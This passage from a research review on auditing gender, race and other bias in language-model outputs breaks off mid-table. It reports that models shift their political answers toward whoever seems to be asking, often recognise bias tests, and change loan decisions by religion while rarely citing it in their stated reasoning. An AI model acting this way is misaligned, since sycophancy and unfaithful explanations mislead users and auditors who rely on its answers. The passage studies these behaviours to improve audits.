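The letters for Kelly and Joseph in the first section came from a small part of an early study of this kind, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023). In the main part, Wan, Pu and colleagues swapped the names and genders in short biographies and asked two models to write a reference letter from each version. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca 4,228. Classifiers then measured the share of sentences in each letter that were formal, positive or agentic (presenting the person as someone who leads and takes the initiative).

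The researchers report t-statistics, which grow with both the number of letters and the size of the difference. If half of the N letters were about each gender, d is roughly 2t/√N. The values below use this formula and are all positive because the scores were higher for men.

| Model | Formality | Positivity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

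For agency in ChatGPT's letters, the p-value is about 10⁻²⁵. That makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but the difference itself is modest.

Wan and colleagues also looked separately at sentences that the biography did not support. In ChatGPT's letters about men, these sentences were more positive and more formal than the letters as a whole. In its letters about women, they were less agentic. One unsupported sentence called a woman "a joy to work with", and another praised a man's "natural comedic talent". A factual audit would count each as one unsupported claim and miss the difference in the kind of praise, which an audit of evaluation would find. Because each sentence is both an unsupported claim and an evaluation, there is no single correct way to divide the bias between facts and evaluation.

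A more recent study measured how forcefully models address different audiences. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked three models to write short messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy to people of a given gender and age group. In the main test, the prompts also gave a theme, such as the economy or patriotism, and a region of the United States. Each model wrote 440 messages, for a total of 1,320. One of the scores measures certainty:

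$$M = \frac{C - H}{C + H}$$

Here C is the number of words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", and H is the number of hedges, such as "might" and "could". A message with one "will" and three "coulds" scores (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. A wider persuasion index adds scores for commands and for verbs that present someone as active and in control.

| Model | Certainty, women | Certainty, men | Persuasion, women | Persuasion, men |
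|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All three models expressed more certainty in messages for men than in messages for women. The differences correspond to a d of 0.28 to 0.35, converted in the same way as the results for the letters. The persuasion index differed significantly for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but not for Mistral. Llama 3.3 wrote more formally to women than to men, and the other two models showed no significant difference in formality, so formality did not follow the pattern found in the letters.

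Islam concludes that adding a theme and a region amplifies the disparities. The evidence is thin because the comparison without that context had only 16 messages per model, too few to test for differences in persuasion or formality. The prompts also told the models whom to address, so some tailoring was part of the task. But there is no obvious reason for a message about solar power to sound less certain when the reader is a woman.

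The studies of letters and messages both show that models judge or address men and women differently. Neither compared these differences with differences in decisions or factual error rates, so neither can show that most of the bias lies in evaluation and framing.

### When the choice looks more biased than the explanation

The claim is less well supported in experiments where a model has to choose something. *BiAxisAudit* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) describes a protocol, called BiAxisBias in the paper's revised version, that starts from 200 English statements expressing stereotypes about characteristics such as gender, religion, age and disability. The researchers turned each statement into many prompts by varying the task type, the perspective, the model's assigned role and the emotional tone.

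In one experiment, eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to give both a choice and a short rationale. For example, a model might have to complete a sentence with one of two words and then explain its answer. A choice counted as evidence of bias if it matched the stereotype. A rationale counted if at least two of three LLM judges decided it endorsed the stereotype, even with reservations. Of the 8,000 responses, 7,959 had both a usable choice and a usable rationale.

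| | Rationale endorses stereotype | Rationale does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped choice | 2,409 (30.3%) | 2,483 (31.2%) | 4,892 (61.5%) |
| Other choice | 240 (3.0%) | 2,827 (35.5%) | 3,067 (38.5%) |
| Total | 2,649 (33.3%) | 5,310 (66.7%) | 7,959 (100%) |

An audit of choices alone would flag 61.5% of the responses, and an audit of rationales alone would flag 33.3%. An audit that flagged a response for either reason would reach

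$$\frac{2{,}409 + 2{,}483 + 240}{7{,}959} = \frac{5{,}132}{7{,}959} = 64.5\%$$

Reading only the rationales would miss 2,483 of these 5,132 responses (48%), while reading only the choices would miss 240 (5%). If both were good measures of bias, the choices would reveal more of it than the rationales.

Individual responses show why that conclusion would be too strong. One prompt asked a model to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology, with "man" or "woman" as the options. The model chose "man" but explained that the sentence expressed an inaccurate stereotype. It may have been identifying the stereotype without agreeing with it.

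In a case with the opposite result, the model had to choose between "young" and "elderly" for a sentence saying that these people are too frail to handle real challenges. It chose "elderly" and explained that older adults are more often frail. The rationale counted as biased, but the choice counted as unbiased because the original statement was about young people, so the disagreement came from the scoring key.

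Gan and colleagues therefore warn that the choice and the rationale are not two validated measures of the same thing, and that combining them would not necessarily give a more accurate result. The two rates also have different baselines. When a prompt gives no evidence for either option, a model choosing at random would pick the stereotyped one half the time, so 61.5% is less alarming than it looks. A model that rejected every stereotype in its rationales would have a rationale rate of 0%. Requiring a choice also affects the answer. When the researchers compared these choices with ones the same models had made without the fixed format, only 61.2% matched.

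The first version of the paper, from May 2026, drew a stronger conclusion, that a developer could control the verdict by controlling whether the auditor inspects the model's choices or its explanations. It treated both as signs of the model's stance and reported that, on average, 63.6% of the signs of bias appeared in only one of the two. Rankings of the eight models by choice and by explanation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.24. In that version, three of the eight models looked more biased in their explanations than in their choices, but in the later experiment every model looked more biased in its choices on every task.

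The revision dropped the stronger conclusion. It also describes a check of 60 responses that the older procedure had labelled as lacking a choice or an explanation. People could code both in 45 of them, so coding errors may account for some of the earlier disagreement. Even the newer figures measure how often models repeat stereotypes and do not compare how a model treats people from different groups.

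### Decisions that change without a stated reason

Experiments with applications for jobs, loans and university places do make that comparison. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for attributes that change a model's decision but are missing from its stated reasons. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in four steps.

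1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might influence the decision, such as gender or a formal writing style.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of every application, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and a statistical test compares the number of decisions that changed in each direction.
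4. An LLM judge checks whether the model's written reasoning cites the attribute as a reason. The researchers report the attribute only if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The size of the effect is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Suppose that 2,500 applications each have two versions, and that mentioning an attribute turns 150 rejections into acceptances and 60 acceptances into rejections. The effect is (150 − 60)/2,500, or 3.6 percentage points. Because changes in opposite directions cancel, random inconsistency in the model's answers does not by itself produce an effect.

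The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured the minority group. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave open whether it is unfair. The hiring test used only one job description, for a software engineer, so the direction of the effects might differ for other jobs.

Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, and the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

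An audit that searched this reasoning for prejudiced remarks would have found nothing. But the framing of the debt changed along with the decision, so an auditor who compared the two explanations might have noticed. Arcuschin and colleagues did not measure how often the framing changed in this way, so their results don't show whether an audit of framing would detect most of the affected decisions. How many it would detect probably also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in only 6%.

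*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a larger study of hiring, also found differences in the decisions themselves. It tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of job applications each. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models, and only one of the 14 favoured names associated with white applicants. Models that favoured names associated with Black applicants also tended to favour women's names. Bias therefore remains in newer models' decisions and has not simply moved into their prose.

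### Where the claim holds and where it fails

Evidence from summaries, letters and persuasive messages mostly supports the claim that bias concentrates in evaluation and framing, if the claim also covers omission. These tasks let a model describe the same person in many ways and do not require it to make a decision. In the care summaries, false diagnoses were rare, but there were clear differences in wording and coverage. The evidence is weaker for everyday advice, because most differences were small and the largest ones changed direction from one model to another.

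The claim that bias concentrates in evaluation and framing fails for hiring, lending and admissions, where the decision depends on the applicant's group. It also fails where models get facts wrong more often for some groups, as Berman and colleagues found for quoted authors, and where they refuse more requests about some groups, as Kashif and colleagues found for North Koreans.

Ranking the components in general would require comparing results like these, and expressing them all as d does not make them comparable. Suppose a model invites 52% of women and 48% of men to an interview. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome near 50% is 0.5, so d is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. If the rates are 7% and 3%, the gap is still four points, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.22 and d rises to 0.18. Both values are well below the 0.48 that Abeliuk and colleagues found for sentiment in employment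 advice, so a ranking by d would put sentiment first. Yet in either case, 40 of every 1,000 men who apply miss an interview they would have had at the women's rate.

Errors in scoring distort the ranking too. Random error increases the spread of the scores, which reduces d, so a component can look less biased just because it is harder to score. Even with perfect scores, an auditor would have to decide how much harm a colder tone does compared with a lost interview or a missing diagnosis, and that depends on what people use the text for.

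## How reliable are the judges and scales that audits use?

In an audit, a human or machine judge gives each text a label, such as "dismissive", or a rating from 1 to 5. The auditor combines these results into a score for each group, compares the scores, and checks whether the difference exceeds a threshold. An error at any of these steps, or a fault in the texts, can change the audit's verdict.

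### From text to verdict

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English test answers in which a length limit had cut one model's answers to a few words. The cut answers produced a 32-point difference between the languages that looked statistically robust. Reading a sample of each model's answers would probably have revealed the fault.

The judge's labels depend a lot on its own prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples they showed the judge. An unbalanced set could raise the scores but did not lower them. Drawing a different set of examples changed the results by up to 18 points, more than any difference between the prompting methods compared.

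Scores also depend on how severe a judge is. Two judges can rank a set of essays identically while one gives much lower marks, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that severity then determines which students pass a threshold. Severity can also change when a developer updates the judge model. If the update comes after an auditor has scored the texts about men but before they score those about women, a change in severity will look like a gender disparity.

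Comparisons between groups mislead when the groups differ in more than the cue being tested, such as a name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models job applications under different names. When they reworded the instructions for part of the sample, they found a raw gap of 0.32 against applicants with Black names. But the two groups had different applications in that part of the sample, and correcting for this reduced the gap to 0.01.

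The threshold for an acceptable judge is also a choice. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) counts the judges whose average rating is more than 0.2 points from the human average on a seven-point scale. Some of those judges might pass if the limit were 0.3, and no outside standard establishes which limit is right.

### A judge that errs more often for one group

Suppose a judge has to flag summaries that make a patient's problems seem trivial, as "two little tumbles" did for Mrs Smith. It catches 90% of such summaries about men but only 60% of those about women, because it often labels belittling language about old women as friendly. It wrongly flags 5% of the summaries without this fault in both groups. The earlier calculation for omissions assumed equal error rates for both groups, but here they differ. If 30% of the summaries about each group have the fault, the judge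 flags 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5% of those about men and 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 21.5% of those about women. The table adds a second case, in which the fault is more common in summaries about women.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: true rate | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Case 1: rate the judge reports | 30.5% | 21.5% | 9 points |
| Case 2: true rate | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
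| Case 2: rate the judge reports | 30.5% | 29.8% | 0.7 points |

The judge creates a false disparity in the first case and hides a real one in the second. A larger sample does not correct these errors. With 1,000 summaries per group, the false gap in the first case has a p-value of about 0.000004. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem either, since the judge labels 89% of the summaries in that case correctly.

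An auditor therefore has to check the judge separately for each group. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) checked an automatic scorer separately for each condition of an experiment, using a second model's labels as the reference. The second model confirmed 79% of the scorer's positive labels in one condition and 96% in another. These percentages come from only 34 and 24 labels, so the difference may be due to chance, but a real difference of that size could distort a comparison between conditions.

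### When people disagree about the label

Checking a judge against people works only if people agree on the right label. Imamovic and colleagues measured this agreement for the three categories of Appraisal Theory. They had 24 linguistics students label sentences from 22 TED talks, with two students per talk, and an experienced linguist labelled a sample of 440 sentences. Three language models then labelled sentences too. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

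| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Judgement has the lowest agreement in four of the five rows. This is a problem for bias audits because judgement covers people's character and behaviour. The models found only 16% to 22% of the sentences that the linguist had labelled as judgement, so an audit that used these models to count judgements of character would miss about four in five. The models often labelled the missed sentences as affect.

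Some of the students' disagreements were mistakes. One student marked "I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation. None of the students was a native speaker of English, and pairs did not discuss their labels afterwards, though discussion might have caught such errors. Other disagreements would probably remain however much the students discussed them. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose appreciation, because the speaker is assessing a period of time, and the other chose judgement. Imamovic and colleagues prefer appreciation but accept that the sentence may also imply a judgement of the people responsible.

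When a category is contested in this way, even careful annotators may disagree, and a single "correct" label misrepresents the evidence. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many rating tasks make people pick one answer even when they think several are reasonable. A judge that matches the recorded answer may only have matched one person's reading.

An auditor can instead let annotators mark every label they would accept, then calculate the disparity under each reading. Suppose some annotators take "she copes well despite her illness" as praise and others find it patronising. If a model writes such sentences equally often about men and women, the disagreement doesn't affect the comparison. But if it writes them mostly about women, the first group will see a bias in women's favour and the second a bias against them. Adding annotators can't resolve this,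 so the auditor has to specify in the audit's standard which reading counts.

### What human reviewers find in free answers

*Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (Healey, Byrum and colleagues, 2025) adapts a well-known multiple-choice test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Each item consists of a description of two people and a question about them. In one item, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The possible answers are the man, the woman and "unknown", which is correct unless the item includes another sentence that identifies the secretary.

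Healey and colleagues removed the answer options and let the model reply in its own words. At first, reviewers scored each reply on many features, such as certainty and quality of reasoning, but they needed long training and still agreed poorly. The researchers then swapped the two people in every item and asked reviewers only whether the two replies were equivalent. A program removed the clearly equivalent pairs, which were most of them, and people sorted the rest.

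Some of the remaining replies were simply wrong, and a multiple-choice test would have caught those. Others fell between the answer options:

- **Preferential bias:** the reply is right both times but more certain about one person. GPT-4o wrote that "the grandfather does not value equal rights", but in the swapped version only that "it appears that the grandson" does not.
- **Implied bias:** the reply says that the answer is unknown, then suggests one person anyway. Asked who has trouble remembering things, GPT-4o called the elderly man the likely answer and added that this was an assumption.
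- **Inclusion bias:** the reply names the right person in one version and both people in the other.
- **Erasure bias:** the reply repeats one person's description ("the straight man") but replaces the other's ("the gay man") with "the person who".

Reviewers also found faults in BBQ itself. In one item, police have arrested a man for a shooting and another man will testify against him. The question is who was responsible, and BBQ's correct answer is the arrested man. A model answered "unknown" because there had been no trial, and more than one reviewer agreed with it. Automatic scoring would have counted that answer as an error. Another item tests the stereotype that Hindus worship idols by contrasting a Hindu with a member of another religion. When that person was Catholic, a reviewer pointed out that the same stereotype exists about Catholics.

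The framework identifies types of bias but does not measure how common they are. A single pair is also weak evidence, since "it appears that" could appear or disappear with any small change of wording. An auditor would need to repeat each swap across many items to find out whether the model generally hedges more for grandsons.

### Scales with a top and a bottom

A scale that ends at 5 cannot record anything higher, which can make a judge look biased when it treats everyone alike. Suppose a sentence of praise raises the judge's underlying score for a text by one point whether the text is about a man or a woman. The underlying score can take any value, but the recorded score stops at 5.

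| | Without praise | With praise | Apparent effect of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, underlying score | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Men, recorded score | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Women, underlying score | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Women, recorded score | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

An auditor who saw only the recorded scores would conclude that the judge gives half as much credit for praise when the text is about a woman. Rounding can create the same false impression in the middle of the scale. An increase of 0.4 from 3.2 to 3.6 raises the rounded score from 3 to 4, but the same increase from 4.0 to 4.4 leaves it at 4.

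*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) used simulated data to show that rounding scores can create interactions between attributes. The underlying scores added up the effects of several attributes, so no attribute changed the effect of another. The scores were then rounded to whole numbers on a fixed scale. A test for interactions that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so more often in 19 of 20 settings. As the paper points out, the interactions do exist in the rounded scores, but it would be a mistake to attribute them to prejudice in whatever produced the scores.

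The top of a scale can also hide a real difference. If a scale ends at 5, texts with underlying scores of 5.2 and 6.0 both receive a 5. A statistical method called a Tobit model can correct for this by treating a recorded 5 as "5 or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy risks, used it to check for ceiling effects. In one experiment, the treatment raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates of its effect were larger than the ordinary ones. Because the method assumes how scores would spread beyond the end of the scale, an auditor should also report how many texts in each group received the highest and lowest scores.

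Judges can also differ in how much of the scale they use. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether models encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, and compares risky conversations with harmless controls. One judge often gave a score of 0 and a second rarely did, so the controls averaged 0.29 with the first judge and 1.21 with the second. This left less room for risky conversations to score higher with the second judge. The number of significant differences fell from 22 of 24 with the first judge to 12 of 24 with the second, and the effects changed direction for two Claude models. The ranking of the models hardly changed (correlation 0.98).

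### Models that adapt to the auditor

A model's answers can depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three standard political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then asked many of the questions again, preceded by a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". For 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, they measured how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

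| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved the models by 28 to 62 points and the progressive one by only 10 to 17. The limits of the scale explain part of this imbalance, since a model that starts at 77% can move at most 23 points further towards the Democrats. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the imbalance also arises because the models already respond to a plain questionnaire as if a left-leaning academic had sent it. When they asked the models who was likely to be asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the stated progressive and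 19% for the stated conservative.

The 75% figure is evidence that a request for a conservative answer is not the full explanation. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as such a request, but the plain questionnaire contains none. The researchers also note that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right. This is weaker evidence, because there are only six models and those that start further left have more room to move.

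On the 30 most partisan questions, the models still leaned left when the asker was described without stated politics. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American", which moved the answers by at most 0.035 on their distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. A single score can therefore reflect the lean for several kinds of user but does not describe how the model answers a conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits vary the stated asker and report how much the answers change.

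Recent models also often recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five of them the purpose of an earlier request to rank identical applicants, and 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. When the applicants' qualifications also varied, the figure was 2%.

### Significant results that do not carry over

A significance test estimates how much a result might change with a new sample of texts. It normally assumes the same judge, so it cannot show whether another judge would reach the same conclusion. Liu, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), using mental health questions from invented patients. Three small models answered the questions, and three small models judged whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a doctor, or to get tests or specialist care.

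The judges' average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.118. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when one label is rare, because two judges that each answer "no" at random 98% of the time will agree on about 96% of texts. In the study, two judges agreed on 97.6% of their labels for tests and specialists, but their kappa was zero.

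Two judges gave opposite results on the same set of answers, both statistically significant. Patients who wrote with few details got more advice to see a doctor than patients who wrote carefully when OLMo was the judge, but less when Qwen was. The treatment labels showed no significant differences by gender or race, so the study has no example of a gender or racial bias finding being reversed. Larger judges may agree more than these did.

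Changing the subject of the decisions can affect an audit's results as much as changing the judge. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. When rating job applications, the models gave Black applicants an average advantage of 0.047 points, about half the published figure of 0.090. The ranking task did not exactly repeat the earlier study's, because it allowed ties.

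### Several judges, blind samples and planted faults

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to add more judges. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to analyse imaginary conflicts between two countries, then swapped the countries' roles. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the differences between the two answers on a scale from 0 to 15. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave average scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically, and their scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons. As in *CoMPASS*, the ranking was more dependable than the size of the scores.

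Adding more LLM judges does not correct errors they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If a model wrote longer texts about one group, a panel of such judges could exaggerate the difference in wordiness. Adding judges also does little to catch omissions, which LLM judges rarely notice without a list of facts to check.

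Publishing agreement levels is useful but can give false reassurance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which six judges rated writing quality and a kappa of 0.66 seemed to support the results. The judges' scores differed between the experimental conditions, but human ratings of the same texts showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges rated texts on one topic 0.15 points higher than people did and texts on another 0.06 points lower. An audit should therefore report agreement for each group and each label, along with the disparity each judge found.

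Human raters who do not know the judges' scores can check the panel from outside. Abboud and colleagues had two such raters score 50 pairs of answers. Half of the pairs were a random sample, and the rest were chosen because they were likely to cause disagreement. On the random half, the raters had a kappa of 0.81 with each other and 0.69 with Claude. Over all 50 pairs, the figures were 0.75 and 0.50, so Claude was less reliable as a judge on the hard cases.

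A sample of this size is too small to correct a measured disparity for the judge's errors. In the first case of the earlier example, suppose people label 100 summaries about women and find 30 that belittle the patient. The estimate that the judge catches 60% of such summaries is then based on only 30 texts, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 77%. Even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly, the corrected rate for women could be anywhere from 23% to 44%.

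Abboud and colleagues also hid the countries' names from the judges, which changed Claude's scores very little. Hiding the group directly tests whether the judge favours it, but this is harder to do for gender, because the rest of the text contains clues. It also hides some faults, such as stereotypes about women, which a judge cannot recognise without knowing that the text is about a woman.

An auditor can also plant a disparity of known size and see whether the audit finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The audit measured a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but it measured a gap of 0.10 as 0.08 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not distinguish a gap that small from zero. To test a judge of framing, an auditor could insert "little tumbles" into equal numbers of summaries about men and women and count how many the judge catches in each group.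 Planting phrases needs far fewer human labels than searching for natural examples, though planted phrases may be easier to spot than the ones a model writes unprompted.

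## Can an audit cover only some parts of a text?

Scoring all six components takes a lot of work, because each one needs its own questions and a judge tested on every group. A partial audit, which deliberately scores only some of them, is often enough, though deciding what to leave out is hard. For example, a program that extracts meeting dates from emails makes no decisions about people, so an auditor would have no selection rates to compare. Some tools also let auditors score one component at a time. FRANZ, for instance, has four dimensions, each with a separate judge that an auditor can run alone.

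### Choosing measures to fit the use

*An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness* (Bouchard, 2024) offers a procedure for this decision. It starts from the use case, which Bouchard defines as a model together with the prompts people will send it. The same model can therefore need different audits in a hospital and a bank.

1. The auditor describes the task and collects a sample of real prompts, ideally 1,000, with 25 responses to each.
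2. The auditor searches the prompts for words that mention a protected group, such as "she" or "son".
3. The auditor chooses measures that suit the task and the result of the search.

The third step works as follows.

| Task | Prompts mention protected groups | Prompts do not |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or summarising text | Toxicity, stereotypes and differences between counterfactual pairs | Toxicity |
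| Recommending items, such as products | Differences between the lists for counterfactual pairs, if the lists ought to match | None |
| Classifying people | Selection rates or error rates for each group | The same, if the auditor knows each person's group |

For classification, the auditor also chooses whether to compare selection rates or errors. Selection rates are the right comparison if the groups should get a favourable result about equally often. Otherwise the auditor compares errors. False negatives matter more when the decision helps people, as a home visit does, and false positives when it punishes them.

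*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that automates the procedure for generated text. The user supplies the prompts and a model. The program searches the prompts for words about gender and race, writes counterfactual versions of those that contain them, collects the responses and calculates the measures. For other characteristics, such as religion, the user must supply the word list.

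In Bouchard's experiments, the now-obsolete GPT-3.5 produced toxic text about 73 times as often when prompted to complete provocative sentences as when prompted to complete mild ones. A single toxicity score for the model would not have described either use accurately.

### A summariser and a hiring assistant

The Smith notes contain "he" or "she", so Bouchard's procedure calls for all three kinds of text measure. One of the counterfactual measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing for gaps. With gendered words masked, the first pair of Smith summaries, which have 26 and 24 words, share a sequence of 13:

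$$R = \frac{2L}{n_1 + n_2} = \frac{2 \times 13}{26 + 24} = 0.52$$

This shows that the summaries differ, but not that one leaves out two falls. Bouchard adds that similarity can be too strict a test where content ought to differ between groups, as in medicine, and that an auditor might then use sentiment alone. Here, sentiment alone would make Mrs Smith look favoured. None of the framework's measures compares a summary with its source, so an auditor of a care summariser should also ask directly whether the summary mentions the falls.

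Bouchard also suggests that these measures may be unnecessary when a person reviews every output. A reviewer who checks Mrs Smith's summary against her notes can add the falls it left out, but may not notice that the model omits falls more often for women.

A hiring assistant that recommends whom to interview and writes a paragraph about each applicant fits two of Bouchard's categories, so the auditor should treat it as two use cases. For the recommendations, Bouchard gives hiring as an example where similar selection rates for men and women may be desirable. If the employer prefers to compare errors, the relevant ones are false negatives, meaning qualified people whom the assistant rejects. If it rejects 10 of 100 qualified men and 25 of 100 qualified women, the false negative rates differ by 15 percentage points. Someone independent has to judge who was qualified, since the employer's past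 decisions may contain the same bias.

The word search can fail for the paragraphs, because CVs rarely contain "he" or "she" and Bouchard's sample list of words for men has no first names. If the assistant received 1,000 CVs from people called Kelly and Joseph, the search might find no protected-group words, and only a toxicity test would then be required. Yet the studies of advice in Spanish showed that a name alone can change what a model writes. An auditor should therefore also look for names, dialect and details such as membership of a women's chess club.

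Bouchard accepts that the framework does not suit general chatbots, because nobody can sample their prompts in advance. A partial audit is hardest to justify for these chatbots, since any component might matter to some user.

### What the rules require

Laws on AI bias also have limited scope. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify employees or candidates.

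The audit covers the tool's decisions. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If it gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose the hiring assistant recommends 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor does not use the paragraphs about the applicants in this calculation. The law sets no minimum ratio.

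The law is still in force, but compliance is doubtful. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The problems included mishandled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

US federal rules for buying language models concern the text itself. A presidential order of July 2025 set out two principles, and Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply them. Truth-seeking requires truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. The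 first principle mainly concerns factual content, while the second mainly concerns evaluation and framing. Neither directly addresses whether a model describes Mr and Mrs Smith differently.

Vought accepts that a use case can make one principle more important than the other. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report bad outputs. Asking for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests is optional. Hickok (2026) criticises Vought's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

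Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. Further purchasing rules followed in October 2026. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the General Services Administration's contract terms for AI took effect on 19 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon issued guidance supporting the two principles.

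The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, so its developers will have to check their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. This duty concerns data more than the wording of outputs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is in force, changed the timetable. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of systems that includes hiring software. The amendments also allow developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (*Article 4a*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

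An employer could meet all these requirements without anyone checking whether the assistant writes warmer paragraphs about men.

### One model and four kinds of prompt

A partial audit leaves out prompts as well as components. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) tested how much the choice of prompts affects the verdict. They had one model (Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024) write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four jobs. They used four kinds of prompt, each with five wordings, and ran each prompt five times at each of two sampling settings.

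The researchers then searched for 12 words that can signal a stereotype, such as "submissive", "aggressive", "emotional" and "quiet". Their rule flags a group if more than 5% of the texts about it contain one of the words.

| Prompt | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of a job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
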